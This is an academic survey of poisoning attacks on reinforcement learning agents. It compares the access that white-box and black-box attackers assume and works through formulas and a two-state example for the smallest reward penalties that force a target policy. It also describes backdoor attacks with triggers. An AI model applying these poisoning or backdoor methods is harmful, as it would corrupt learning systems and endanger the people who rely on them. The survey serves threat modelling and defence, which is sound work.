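# Black-box training-time attacks on reinforcement learning and the access they assume

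## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. It acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Engineers use it for robot control, recommendation and, more recently, training language models. A training-time attack, also known as poisoning, corrupts what the agent experiences while it learns, so that it learns behaviour that suits the attacker. Researchers call such an attack white-box when it relies on inside knowledge of the agent or its surroundings, and black-box when it works without some or all of that knowledge.

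### The training loop

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) treats choosing the next track on a music service as reinforcement learning. The *state* is the user's listening history, and the *action* is the track the agent chooses next. The *reward* is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track the user heard, so a liked track played to the end earns 1.1 and a track skipped at once earns close to nothing. The service adds the track and the user's response to the history, which gives the next state. In a system that learns as it runs, an algorithm regularly uses the accumulated record to update the *policy*, the rule that gives the agent's action, or action probabilities, in each state. The agent and the algorithm together make up the *learner*.

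The standard model of the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The music service's state therefore has to include the listening history, because the last song alone would be a poor guide to the next response.

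The agent's aim is to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Matveev and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.9$, so a like three tracks from now is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ of a like today. Two functions summarise how good a policy $\pi$ is. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The *Q function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

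$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The second term matters for poisoning because it makes an action's value depend on the value of the state it leads to. A false reward in one state therefore also distorts the values of the states that come before it.

Algorithms differ in what they learn. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate Q and then pick the action with the highest estimate. After each step they nudge the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state:

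$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises the expected return. Most of them learn only from the latest batch of experience. Many value-based learners keep old experience in a buffer and reuse it, and there a single corrupted record can feed into many updates.

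A learner that always took the action it currently rates highest might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. The simplest method, one of several in Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the learner takes the highest-rated action with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random one otherwise. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it takes the highest-rated action 95 per cent of the time and the other action 5 per cent.

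Exploration costs reward, and *regret* measures how much. If training runs over $K$ episodes, the $k$-th starting in state $s_1^k$ with policy $\pi^k$, the regret is the total shortfall against the optimal policy:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[V^*(s_1^k) - V^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\right]$$

A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, which is the best worst-case rate for small environments with a finite list of states, a regret of 100 after ten thousand steps becomes 1,000 after a million, and the average regret per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Because mistakes become rare, an attacker can predict the end point of learning, and exploit it, without knowing which algorithm the agent uses.

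All of this describes *online* learning, in which the agent gathers its own data by interacting with the environment. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction. Matveev and colleagues trained their recommender this way, on logs from an earlier system. An offline learner cannot find out what would have happened if the earlier system had played something else.

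### Points of write access

An attacker can change the outcome of training only by changing something in the loop. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) classifies attacks by which part of the loop they alter.

The reward signal is the most obvious place to interfere. In a recommender that learns from clicks, an attacker can fake a click or block a real one before it reaches the learner. The learner then receives $r_t + \Delta_t$ instead of the true reward $r_t$, while everything else in the record stays genuine. The attacker doesn't necessarily have to break into the system. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that when rewards come from human feedback, an ordinary user can give malicious feedback.

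The attacker can also falsify the observed state. Sun and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who raises a teenager's recorded age, so that the recommender learns from and acts on a false profile. Rewards and states travel from the environment to the learner, and an attacker with access to that channel may be able to change either.

An attacker can also change the agent's actions before they reach the environment. For example, if the agent commands a car to steer 90 degrees left, the attacker can add force to the wheel so that the car turns 100 degrees. Liu and Lai (2021) studied this attack in detail in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. The agent receives the reward and next state that the substituted action produced, but its algorithm attributes them to the action it chose. The attacker has less power than one who controls the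 rewards, because it can only bring about outcomes that the environment already offers. Liu and Lai therefore had to exclude some goals. If the attacker's target policy is the worst one available, there is no worse action to substitute when the agent deviates from it, so the attacker cannot make the policy look good without also interfering when the agent already follows it.

An attacker can also change the environment itself. Sun and colleagues gave the example of a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze, where an intruder adds a second piece of cheese. The training data accurately record the altered environment, so a check for data tampering would find nothing wrong. Some attackers change rewards in this way, while others change the *dynamics*, meaning how states follow from actions. In the experiments of *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023),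 an agent crosses a five-by-five grid of simulated mountains, and the attacker adjusts the heights of the cells. The agent's chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on their relative height. In physical systems, gravity and surface friction similarly affect the dynamics. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, argued that such settings are especially vulnerable because third parties can often access them and the agent is affected by them without observing them directly.

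The stored dataset is the natural target when an agent learns offline. Someone with access to the music service's logs could turn skips into likes for one artist before training starts. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a tutorial from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, covers this case with an attacker who edits only the recorded rewards. An attacker could also edit the recorded actions, which Sun and colleagues showed has the same effect as swapping actions during execution. They excluded this attack for online learners, which can easily compare the recorded actions with the ones they took. An offline learner can't make that comparison because it never took the actions in its dataset.

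### What the attacker wants

Poisoning differs from a *test-time* attack, in which the attacker feeds misleading inputs to an agent whose training has finished and whose policy is fixed, for example by adding noise to a camera image. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that such an attack can do severe damage but leaves the policy unchanged. Once the noise is removed, the agent behaves properly again. Poisoning changes the policy, so the harm outlasts the attack, as when the mouse keeps looking for the extra cheese after the intruder has removed it. However, the attacker needs access during training, which is often harder to get than access afterwards.

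The crudest goal is to make the agent perform badly, which formally means minimising the expected return of the policy it ends up with. A more ambitious attacker tries to make the agent adopt a particular *target policy*, written $\pi^\dagger$ in papers. The two goals are related, since performing badly amounts to adopting any policy whose value falls below some threshold. Sun and colleagues argued that making the agent perform badly is the harder goal for attackers who know nothing about the environment, because they must first learn what bad behaviour looks like there and then steer the agent towards it. An attacker who already has a target policy doesn't need the first step.

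A *backdoor* is a target policy that matches the best policy in every ordinary situation and misbehaves only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears. In the MPI-SWS tutorial's example, a car drives normally until a sticker appears in the scene, then accelerates hard. Poor overall performance tends to show up in the training statistics, but a backdoor can stay hidden until someone activates it. This difference motivated the work in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025).

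### What an attack costs

With unlimited changes an attacker could rewrite the agent's whole experience, so the interesting results concern attacks on a budget. In their reward-poisoning work, Xu and colleagues counted the number of corrupted steps, $C$, and the largest change at any one step, $B$:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_t \neq 0], \qquad B = \max_t |\Delta_t|$$

The experiments also limited the total change within an episode. An attacker can reach the same total by changing a few rewards a lot or many rewards a little. Changing 100 rewards by 5 points each and changing 1,000 rewards by half a point each both add up to 500 points. The first attack leaves fewer traces and the second leaves smaller ones, so which is stealthier depends on what the defender is looking for.

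Other papers measure attacks differently, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Liu and Lai counted how often the attacker replaces an action, since a replaced action has no obvious size. Sun and colleagues limited how many training iterations the attacker may alter and how much it may change in each. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined effort and success into one number, the total change in rewards plus a fixed penalty for every step on which the learner departs from the target policy.

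The choice of measure also depends on when the attacker acts. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, observed that for a single alteration made before the agent computes its policy, researchers usually measure the largest change to any state and action. When the agent learns online, the changes add up with every step, so even a small one can produce a large total. For example, if the attacker adds a small reward bonus to the target policy's actions, a successful attack makes the agent take those actions nearly all the time, and the attacker has to keep adding the bonus for as long as training lasts. Leaving the target actions unchanged and penalising the alternatives requires less total change, because a successful attack makes the alternatives rare.

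### Why a moving dataset is different

Most early research on poisoning concerned supervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed list of inputs and correct answers. The basic attack is to change some of the answers. This applies directly to *behaviour cloning*, a way of training an agent to copy the actions in a set of demonstrations. The attacker replaces each recorded action with the one the target policy would have taken, and the agent learns to copy that instead. Most reinforcement learners infer good actions from rewards rather than copying demonstrations, and the online ones produce their own data as they learn.

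An attacker of an online learner has no complete dataset to optimise against. The attacker sees only the experience so far and must decide whether to use part of the attack budget now, without knowing what comes later. The attacker also cannot judge each record in isolation. Sun and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who sees that one action earns less reward than another in the current state and lures the agent into taking it. If that action leads, some steps later, to a state with a much higher reward, the attack has helped the agent.

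The other difference is that corrupting feedback now changes which data the learner collects later. Suppose a recommender with the $\epsilon$-greedy rule from above chooses between two songs, and the listener likes song A on 60 per cent of plays and song B on 50 per cent. Without an attack, the system would settle on A and play it 95 per cent of the time. If an attacker blocks enough of the early likes for A to push its estimate below B's, the system switches to B and plays A only one time in twenty. If the attacker then stops, honest feedback will eventually correct the estimate, but slowly, because A is played so rarely. An attacker who continues has to tamper only with those rare plays of A. Xu and colleagues designed their reward-poisoning attacks to exploit this weakness, since a learner under attack may sample the better options too rarely to find out that they are better.

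The feedback between policy and data both helps and hinders an attacker. Sun and colleagues concluded that the same amount of interference can damage a reinforcement learner more than a supervised one, but that the attacker will find it harder to achieve a specific goal, because the altered behaviour may take the agent into parts of the environment the attacker did not foresee.

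## What "white-box" and "black-box" say about an attacker's access

An attacker who wants to exploit the feedback between policy and data needs to know something about the training loop. Researchers describe this knowledge with two terms from software testing. A white-box tester can read a program's code, while a black-box tester sees only its inputs and outputs. The terms are clear when there is only one program, but a poisoning attack involves both a learner and an environment, and papers differ on which one the terms describe.

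Sun and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and copies its policy parameters at every iteration, but starts with no knowledge of the environment. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the white-box attacker has almost the opposite access. It knows the environment's exact rewards and transition probabilities, but its attack has to work on any no-regret learner. The white-box attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* knows both the environment and the learner, and reads the learner's current table of Q estimates at every step. It lacks only the outcomes of future random draws. Liu and Lai define a white-box attacker as one who knows the environment, the agent's algorithm or earlier policies, or all of these, but the white-box attack they analyse uses only knowledge of the environment.

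The confusion has affected how researchers read each other's work. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) state that their attacker knows the true rewards and transitions but not the agent's algorithm or internal parameters. Sun and colleagues nevertheless list the paper among those with "omniscient" attackers, who also know the learner's model. Their own definition depends on what the attacker knows about the learner, so by that definition this attacker is partly black-box.

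### What the attacker may know

Knowing the learner's algorithm means knowing its update rule, and perhaps settings such as the step size. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot see the learner's policy parameters, so it trains an imitation of the policy on the same data, using the learner's update rule. It therefore has to know whether the learner runs, for example, PPO or A2C, two common policy-gradient algorithms. Yinglun Xu and colleagues, whose reward-poisoning attacks don't need the update rule, objected that a real black-box attacker would not know it. An attacker could guess, since a handful of algorithms dominate deep reinforcement learning, but a wrong guess would make its predictions less reliable.

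Attackers who don't know the learning algorithm usually still assume something about how well it works. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the agent either computes the best policy or is a no-regret learner. The attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* also assumes no-regret learning, but doesn't know how fast the regret grows. Assuming no-regret learning is mild in small environments, where many algorithms have proven regret bounds. For deep reinforcement learning, Yinglun Xu and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume the learner is efficient, because theory does not guarantee it. The black-box theorem of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues requires a much stronger assumption, because it covers only learners similar to the algorithm UCRL, which build a model of the environment and act as though anything still uncertain is as favourable as the data allow.

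An attacker can know a network's architecture without knowing its current parameters. A developer may publish the architecture, which normally stays the same throughout training. The parameters change with every update, so a stolen copy soon goes out of date. An attacker who tracks them throughout training, as some white-box attackers do, needs continued access to the training system.

An attacker may also know only part of how the environment works. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Hang Xu and colleagues) separates knowing how the environment responds to the agent from knowing how its adjustable settings produce that response. Its attacker can change the wind in a simulated Moon landing without knowing beforehand how the wind will move the spacecraft. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Hang Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker has full knowledge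 of the environment and of a practice learner, but not of the real one, which may run a different algorithm.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' black-box attacker has another kind of partial knowledge. They study environments in which a list of numerical features, $\phi(s,a)$, describes each state and action, and the expected reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of those features:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$$

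The transition probabilities are also linear in the features. In the theorem, the attacker has the feature map $\phi$ but not the weights $\theta_h$ or the transition probabilities. How much the attacker learns from $\phi$ depends on the environment. If there are only a few states and actions, the features can be a separate label for each pair, and the attacker learns little more than which states and actions exist. In a robot simulation with continuous positions and speeds, someone has to learn a useful feature map from experience, which is a large part of learning how the environment works. In the experiments, the black-box attacker has to estimate the feature map as well, so the paper uses "black-box" for two attackers with different knowledge.

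By this standard, the attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* starts with very little access, because it has no prior knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or the learner's algorithm. But it faces a succession of learners in the same environment and can study the early ones before it attacks the rest.

Specifying the target policy can require knowledge of the environment. An instruction such as "always go right", which Sun and colleagues used in two simple environments, requires hardly any. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues wanted to make a simulated two-legged robot run backwards, so they first obtained a target policy by changing the environment's rewards and training an agent there. A real attacker would need the environment, or a good simulator, to do the same. The attacker in *Spiking Pitch Black* also needs an environment it can reset, because it develops its strategy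 by starting again many times with a practice learner. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, ruled out any direct interaction with the environment. They gave the example of market making, where an attacker would have to trade in a real market to learn how it responds, which could be unrealistically expensive.

### When the attacker can act

Some attackers have to alter each reward on its way to the learner, while Sun and colleagues' attacker sees a whole batch of experience before the learner uses it. The attacker in *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) has broken into the machine that runs the training and edits an episode after it finishes.

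Rathbun and colleagues argue that waiting until the end of an episode to tamper requires the same access as tampering at every step and gives the attacker more information. That is true for an attacker already on the training machine, but not for one who controls only the connection between a sensor and the learner, because the earlier rewards have already passed through it by the end of the episode. Yinglun Xu and colleagues similarly objected that Sun and colleagues' attack cannot work if the learner updates after each step, because the attacker cannot change data the learner has already used.

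An attacker may also act only once before deployment. In *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset for offline learning without knowing which algorithm the buyer or downloader will use, and has no part in the training that follows. After deployment, the attacker must return to display the trigger, for example by putting a small sign beside a road.

The table sets out these differences. "No" means that the attack does not require the knowledge, although it may still assume a competent learner.

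| Work | Algorithm | Architecture | Current parameters | Rewards and transitions | Data the attacker reads | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks* (2020) | Yes | Yes, a Q-table | Yes | Yes | States, actions, rewards | Rewards | Each step |
| Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) | No | No | No | Yes | None, or current state and action | Rewards or transitions | Once before planning, or each step |
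| Sun and colleagues (2020) | Yes | White-box version | White-box version | No | States, actions, rewards | States, actions or rewards | After each batch |
| *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) | No | No | No | No | States, actions, rewards | Rewards | Each step |
| Liu and Lai (2021) | No | No | No | White-box version | States, actions, rewards | Actions | Each step |
| Hang Xu and colleagues (2021) | Practice learner only | Practice learner only | Practice learner only | Yes | Learner's behaviour | Environment settings | At intervals in training |
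| Yinglun Xu and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No | No | States, actions, rewards | Rewards | Each step |
| Hang Xu and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No | No | States, actions | Environment settings | At intervals in training |
| Gong and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No | No | The stored dataset | Stored states, actions, rewards | Once before training |
| Rathbun and colleagues (2024) | No | No | No | No | Complete episodes | States, rewards | After each episode |
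| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) | Class of learner | No | No | White-box: yes. Black-box theorem: feature map | States, actions, rewards | Rewards | Each step |

An attack with four "No"s in its row can still use information that the columns don't cover. SleeperNets, for example, uses the learner's discount factor to calculate the false rewards.

### Reading and rewriting the training data

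Most attackers in the table who know nothing beforehand still read every state and action, and usually every reward, during training. Several can also change any reward before the learner receives it. This is strong access, which the term "black-box" does not indicate.

The everyday examples in these papers often involve people with much less access than the attackers analyzed. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* describes a malicious seller who posts fake purchases and reviews on a shopping site. Like the attacker in the analysis, the seller doesn't know how the site's algorithm works, but the seller also can't watch every interaction between the site and its customers or set the reward for each one. Similarly, a listener in the music service from the previous section controls the rewards only for tracks the service plays to that listener. To attack the whole system in the way most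 of the black-box papers describe, the listener would have to get between the app and the training system.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* mentions a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Soon after its release in 2016, Twitter users taught it to make racist and misogynistic remarks by talking to it. They had far less inside knowledge than the attacker in the paper.

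An attacker could plausibly see all the data and know little else. Liu and Lai point out that their attacker needs only to hijack the communication between agent and environment, without breaking into either. A compromised supplier of logging software might be in that position, handling every record without seeing the training code. But this intruder in the data pipeline is very different from a malicious ordinary user, and a defence against one may not work against the other.

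Research on attacks after training has started to distinguish the ability to read data from the ability to alter it. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) compares an attacker who can read and alter agents' observations to someone intercepting messages. It compares an attacker who can add disturbances without reading anything to someone who feeds a GPS receiver a false position. The table includes no attacker who is this restricted and doesn't already know the environment. Yet an outsider who leaves fake reviews is closer to the GPS spoofer than to the interceptor, because the outsider can't see most of the data.

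The permitted changes vary too. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' black-box attacker must keep false rewards between 0 and 1, the same range as genuine ones. Other attackers can change a reward by any amount up to a limit. Such adjustments may be impossible in a system that records only clicks, because the attacker can only turn a click into no click or the reverse.

Computing power is another form of access. Yinglun Xu and colleagues assume an attacker without enough memory or processing power to learn from past observations. They criticise Sun and colleagues' attack partly because it takes more computation than the learner uses.

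### Which attacker to plan for

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything about it except the key. This rule, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, is now standard in computer security. Designs leak through staff, documents and captured equipment, and they are slower and harder to replace than keys, so a system that depends on a secret design may fail all at once.

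The principle is a good reason not to rely on keeping the learning algorithm secret. If a company's only protection is that nobody outside knows it uses PPO, one former employee can remove that protection by disclosing it. The principle applies almost literally to the attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, who knows everything except future random draws, which serve as the key.

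The principle fits other kinds of knowledge less well. The agent's parameters change during training, so a leaked copy does not stay useful the way a leaked design does. The environment's transition probabilities may be unknown to everyone. Yinglun Xu and colleagues noted that even the learning agent may not know them, so a company's employees may have nothing to leak. An attacker may be able to work them out by watching, as the attacker in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* does, but this requires reading the training data for a long period. That replaces an assumption about the attacker's knowledge with one about its access.

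The other argument for assuming a knowing attacker is that it gives a worst case. If an attacker who knows everything cannot succeed, one who knows less and can make the same changes cannot succeed either. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* proves such a result for Q-learning. If the attacker can change each reward only by less than a certain threshold, the learner eventually settles on the best policy. This guarantee would be much less useful if it depended on the attacker's ignorance. Yinglun Xu and colleagues, who otherwise want realistic attackers, warned that testing against weak attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Their example was a robust learning algorithm whose developers had tested it against an attack that turned out to be inefficient.

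One objection to assuming white-box access is that a successful attack that needs the exact transition probabilities shows only what someone with those probabilities could do. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to earlier work, suggesting that the threats anticipated there "might be pessimistic", and Hang Xu and colleagues argued that all-knowing attackers pose a limited threat to real systems. An attacker who can read the parameters at every update might also be able to overwrite them, and would then have little reason to poison rewards.

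Researchers who study white-box attacks can argue that these often lead to more practical ones. Liu and Lai defended white-box analysis this way, and designed their black-box attack to approximate their white-box one. The 2021 black-box reward attack likewise builds on a formula that Rakhsha and colleagues published in 2020 for an attacker who knew the environment. An attack that looks unrealistic may become practical once someone finds a way to estimate the knowledge it requires. Sceptics can fairly respond that the attacker must still see and change a great deal of data.

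Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear what an experiment is meant to show. A successful attack is better evidence of a threat when the attacker knows little, because anyone with more knowledge and the same powers could do it too. For evidence of safety, it is better to show that an attacker with full knowledge fails, since anyone with less should also fail. This last inference requires a proof covering every possible attack, because a single white-box method may fail only because it is a poor method.

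Neither argument justifies generous assumptions about write access. Kerckhoffs asked cryptographers to assume that the enemy understood the cipher, not that the enemy could rewrite each message before the sender encrypted it. How a system collects its data determines whether an attacker can change every reward, one user's rewards or a single published dataset, and the system's operators can often find out which.

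## Attacks with full knowledge of the learner or the environment

An attacker who knows the environment can calculate in advance how large a change is needed to make the learner adopt the target policy. Attackers who know less must estimate the same quantities, or make more or larger changes to compensate. The white-box calculations, which grew out of research with a benign aim, therefore provide a baseline for judging black-box attacks.

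### From incentives to poisoned rewards

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies how an interested party can steer an agent by offering incentives. The interested party attaches a bonus to each state, and the agent plans to maximise the sum of its own rewards and the bonuses. Bonuses cannot be negative, each has a maximum size, and the expected total must stay within a budget. Unlike poisoned rewards, these incentives are real, but an agent that simply maximises the rewards it receives responds to both in the same way.

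Zhang and Parkes showed that finding the most valuable behaviour that an interested party can induce within its budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The difficulty comes from choosing among the many policies the party might like. If the desired policy is fixed in advance, as it is for an attacker with a target policy, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) worked out this version in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*.

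The 2008 paper also covers an interested party who doesn't know what the agent wants. The party guesses rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour and offers incentives that should work if the guess is right. When the agent does something else, the party can rule out that guess and others like it. In simulations with up to 20 states and 5 actions, this process took very few rounds.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

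*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on offline learning. The learner estimates the transition probabilities $\hat P$ and the rewards $\hat R$ from a stored dataset, then computes the best policy for that estimated environment. The attacker has the dataset, knows how the learner makes its estimates, and can rewrite any recorded reward. The attacker doesn't need access to the true environment because the learner uses only the dataset.

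If $r^0$ is the list of original rewards and $r$ the poisoned list, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{r}\ \|r - r^0\| \quad \text{such that } \pi^\dagger \text{ is the only optimal policy for } \hat P \text{ and } \hat R(r)$$

The condition contains a second optimisation problem, namely the learner's own search for the best policy. Problems nested like this are usually hard, because each candidate for $r$ requires a fresh run of the learner's training. Ma and colleagues avoided the nesting by using the fact that the attacker already knows which policy the learner should end up with. They replaced the learner's search with two sets of linear conditions. One is the Bellman equation with the target action in place of the maximum:

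$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, Q(s', \pi^\dagger(s'))$$

The other requires the target action in each state to beat every alternative $a$ by a margin $m$, so that $Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + m$. The resulting problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local optimum.

A solution always exists if the attacker has complete freedom over the rewards. The attacker can choose the Q values it wants, say $m$ for every target action and 0 for everything else, and solve the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce them. These rewards are $(1-\gamma)m$ for target actions and $-\gamma m$ for the rest. The MPI-SWS tutorial points out that some target policies become impossible if the reward can depend only on the state and not on the action. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later characterised when reward poisoning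 can succeed.

How much the attacker must change depends on how bad the target policy looks in the clean data. Let $D$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's Q value falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. For the attack that keeps the largest single change as small as possible, that change lies between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)D \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)D$$

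With $\gamma = 0.9$, the range is wide, from $0.05D$ to $0.95D$, but the attacker can calculate it from the dataset before deciding whether to attack.

In their experiments, Ma and colleagues measured the size of both the original rewards and the changes to them as the square root of the sum of squares. In one grid world, making the agent take a different route to its goal required a change of 2.64 to rewards of size 21.61, or about 12 per cent. A second grid had two goals, and the agent preferred the nearer one because it lost a point with every step. Sending it to the farther goal took a change of 0.38 to rewards of size 11.09, or about 3 per cent. In the third experiment, the controller of a simulated vehicle had learned from 400 records to drive to a particular point. A change of 0.73 to rewards of size 112.94, or 0.6 per cent, sent the vehicle to a different point one unit away. Per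 record, that is a typical change of about 0.04 to a reward of typical size 5.6.

These percentages don't reliably measure stealth, because adding the same constant to every reward would change the percentage without changing the best policy in these continuing tasks. The vehicle's attacker also had a modest aim, since the new destination was close to the old one and the target policy had to be one this type of controller could produce. A defender would do better to compare the change with the ordinary noise in the rewards.

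### The smallest penalty that works

An online learner has no finished dataset to rewrite, so Rakhsha and colleagues attacked the environment as the learner perceives it. Their attacker designs a false reward function under which the target policy is best, and gives the learner rewards from that function throughout training. Any competent learner should then find the target policy.

Rakhsha and colleagues measure a policy by its *score*, the average reward per step. In the extended version of the paper, which also covers discounted rewards, the score is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that a constant reward of 1 gives a score of 1. The attacker wants the target policy's score to exceed every other policy's by at least $\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is a safety margin and has nothing to do with the exploration rate in the $\epsilon$-greedy rule.)

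Checking every other policy would be hopeless even in small environments. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,575 of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the *neighbouring policies*, those that differ from the target in a single state, and there are just 30 of these. Write $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ for the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the target elsewhere. The difference between the two scores is

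$$\rho(\pi^\dagger) - \rho(\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}) = \mu(s)\,\left[V(s) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the value functions of the target policy, and $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the neighbour spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The bracket is the loss from departing from the target once, and $\mu(s)$ is how often the neighbour does so.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions alone and lowers the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ by an amount $x$. The target policy never takes that action, so $V$ stays the same everywhere. $Q(s,a)$ falls by exactly $x$, because it consists of the immediate reward plus the value of following the target afterwards. $\mu(s)$ doesn't change either, since it depends only on the transitions. The requirement becomes

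$$\mu(s)\,\left[V(s) - Q(s,a) + x\right] \ge \epsilon$$

and the smallest reduction that satisfies it is

$$x(s,a) = \left[Q(s,a) - V(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+$$

where $[\cdot]^+$ means that a negative result counts as zero. An action that is already bad enough needs no penalty. For the others, the attacker cancels whatever the learner would gain by departing from the target, then adds a margin. The margin grows where the neighbour seldom goes, because a penalty that the agent rarely meets has little effect on its average. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a state that takes up half the time needs a margin of 0.1, and one that takes up a hundredth needs 5.

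Each reduction depends only on its own state and action, so the attacker minimises each one separately. The same reductions are optimal whether the attacker wants to limit the largest change or the sum of all changes, provided it makes no changes to the target actions.

### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move. An episode is equally likely to begin in either state, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The only reward is 1 for staying in state 2, so the best policy is to get to state 2 and remain there. The attacker wants the learner to stay in state 1 and move out of state 2.

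Under the target policy the agent never earns anything, so $V$ is 0 in both states. Moving from state 1 earns nothing now and nothing later, which gives $Q(1,\text{move}) = 0$. Staying in state 2 once and then following the target earns 1, so $Q(2,\text{stay}) = 1$. The neighbour that moves from state 1 also moves from state 2. It alternates between them and spends half its time in each. The neighbour that stays in state 2 also stays in state 1, so it remains wherever it began, and again $\mu = 0.5$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the reductions are

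$$x(1,\text{move}) = 0 - 0 + \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.1, \qquad x(2,\text{stay}) = 1 - 0 + \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 1.1$$

Moving from state 1 brings no advantage, but without the penalty of 0.1, moving back and forth would score exactly as well as the target policy, and the learner might settle on that instead.

After the attack, both non-target actions earn $-0.1$ and both target actions earn 0. There are only four policies, so it is easy to check them all:

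| In state 1 | In state 2 | True score | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Move (target) | 0 | 0 |
| Move | Move | 0 | −0.05 |
| Stay | Stay | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Move | Stay | 0.75 | −0.1 |

For example, an agent that always stays earns nothing if it starts in state 1. If it starts in state 2, it earns $-0.1$ at every step, for a return of $-0.1/(1-0.5) = -0.2$. The average over the two starting states is $-0.1$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $-0.05$. Both neighbours score below the target by exactly the required margin, and the attack has made the originally optimal policy the worst one.

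### Why the average cost vanishes

The learner cannot tell that its rewards are false. It faces an ordinary environment with consistent rewards, so any guarantee about its regret still holds. In the two-state example, the best possible total reward after the attack is 0, and each departure from the target loses 0.1. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, a learner with a regret of 100 after ten thousand steps has made 1,000 departures, or one every ten steps. After a million steps, its regret is 1,000 and it has made 10,000 departures, or one every hundred steps.

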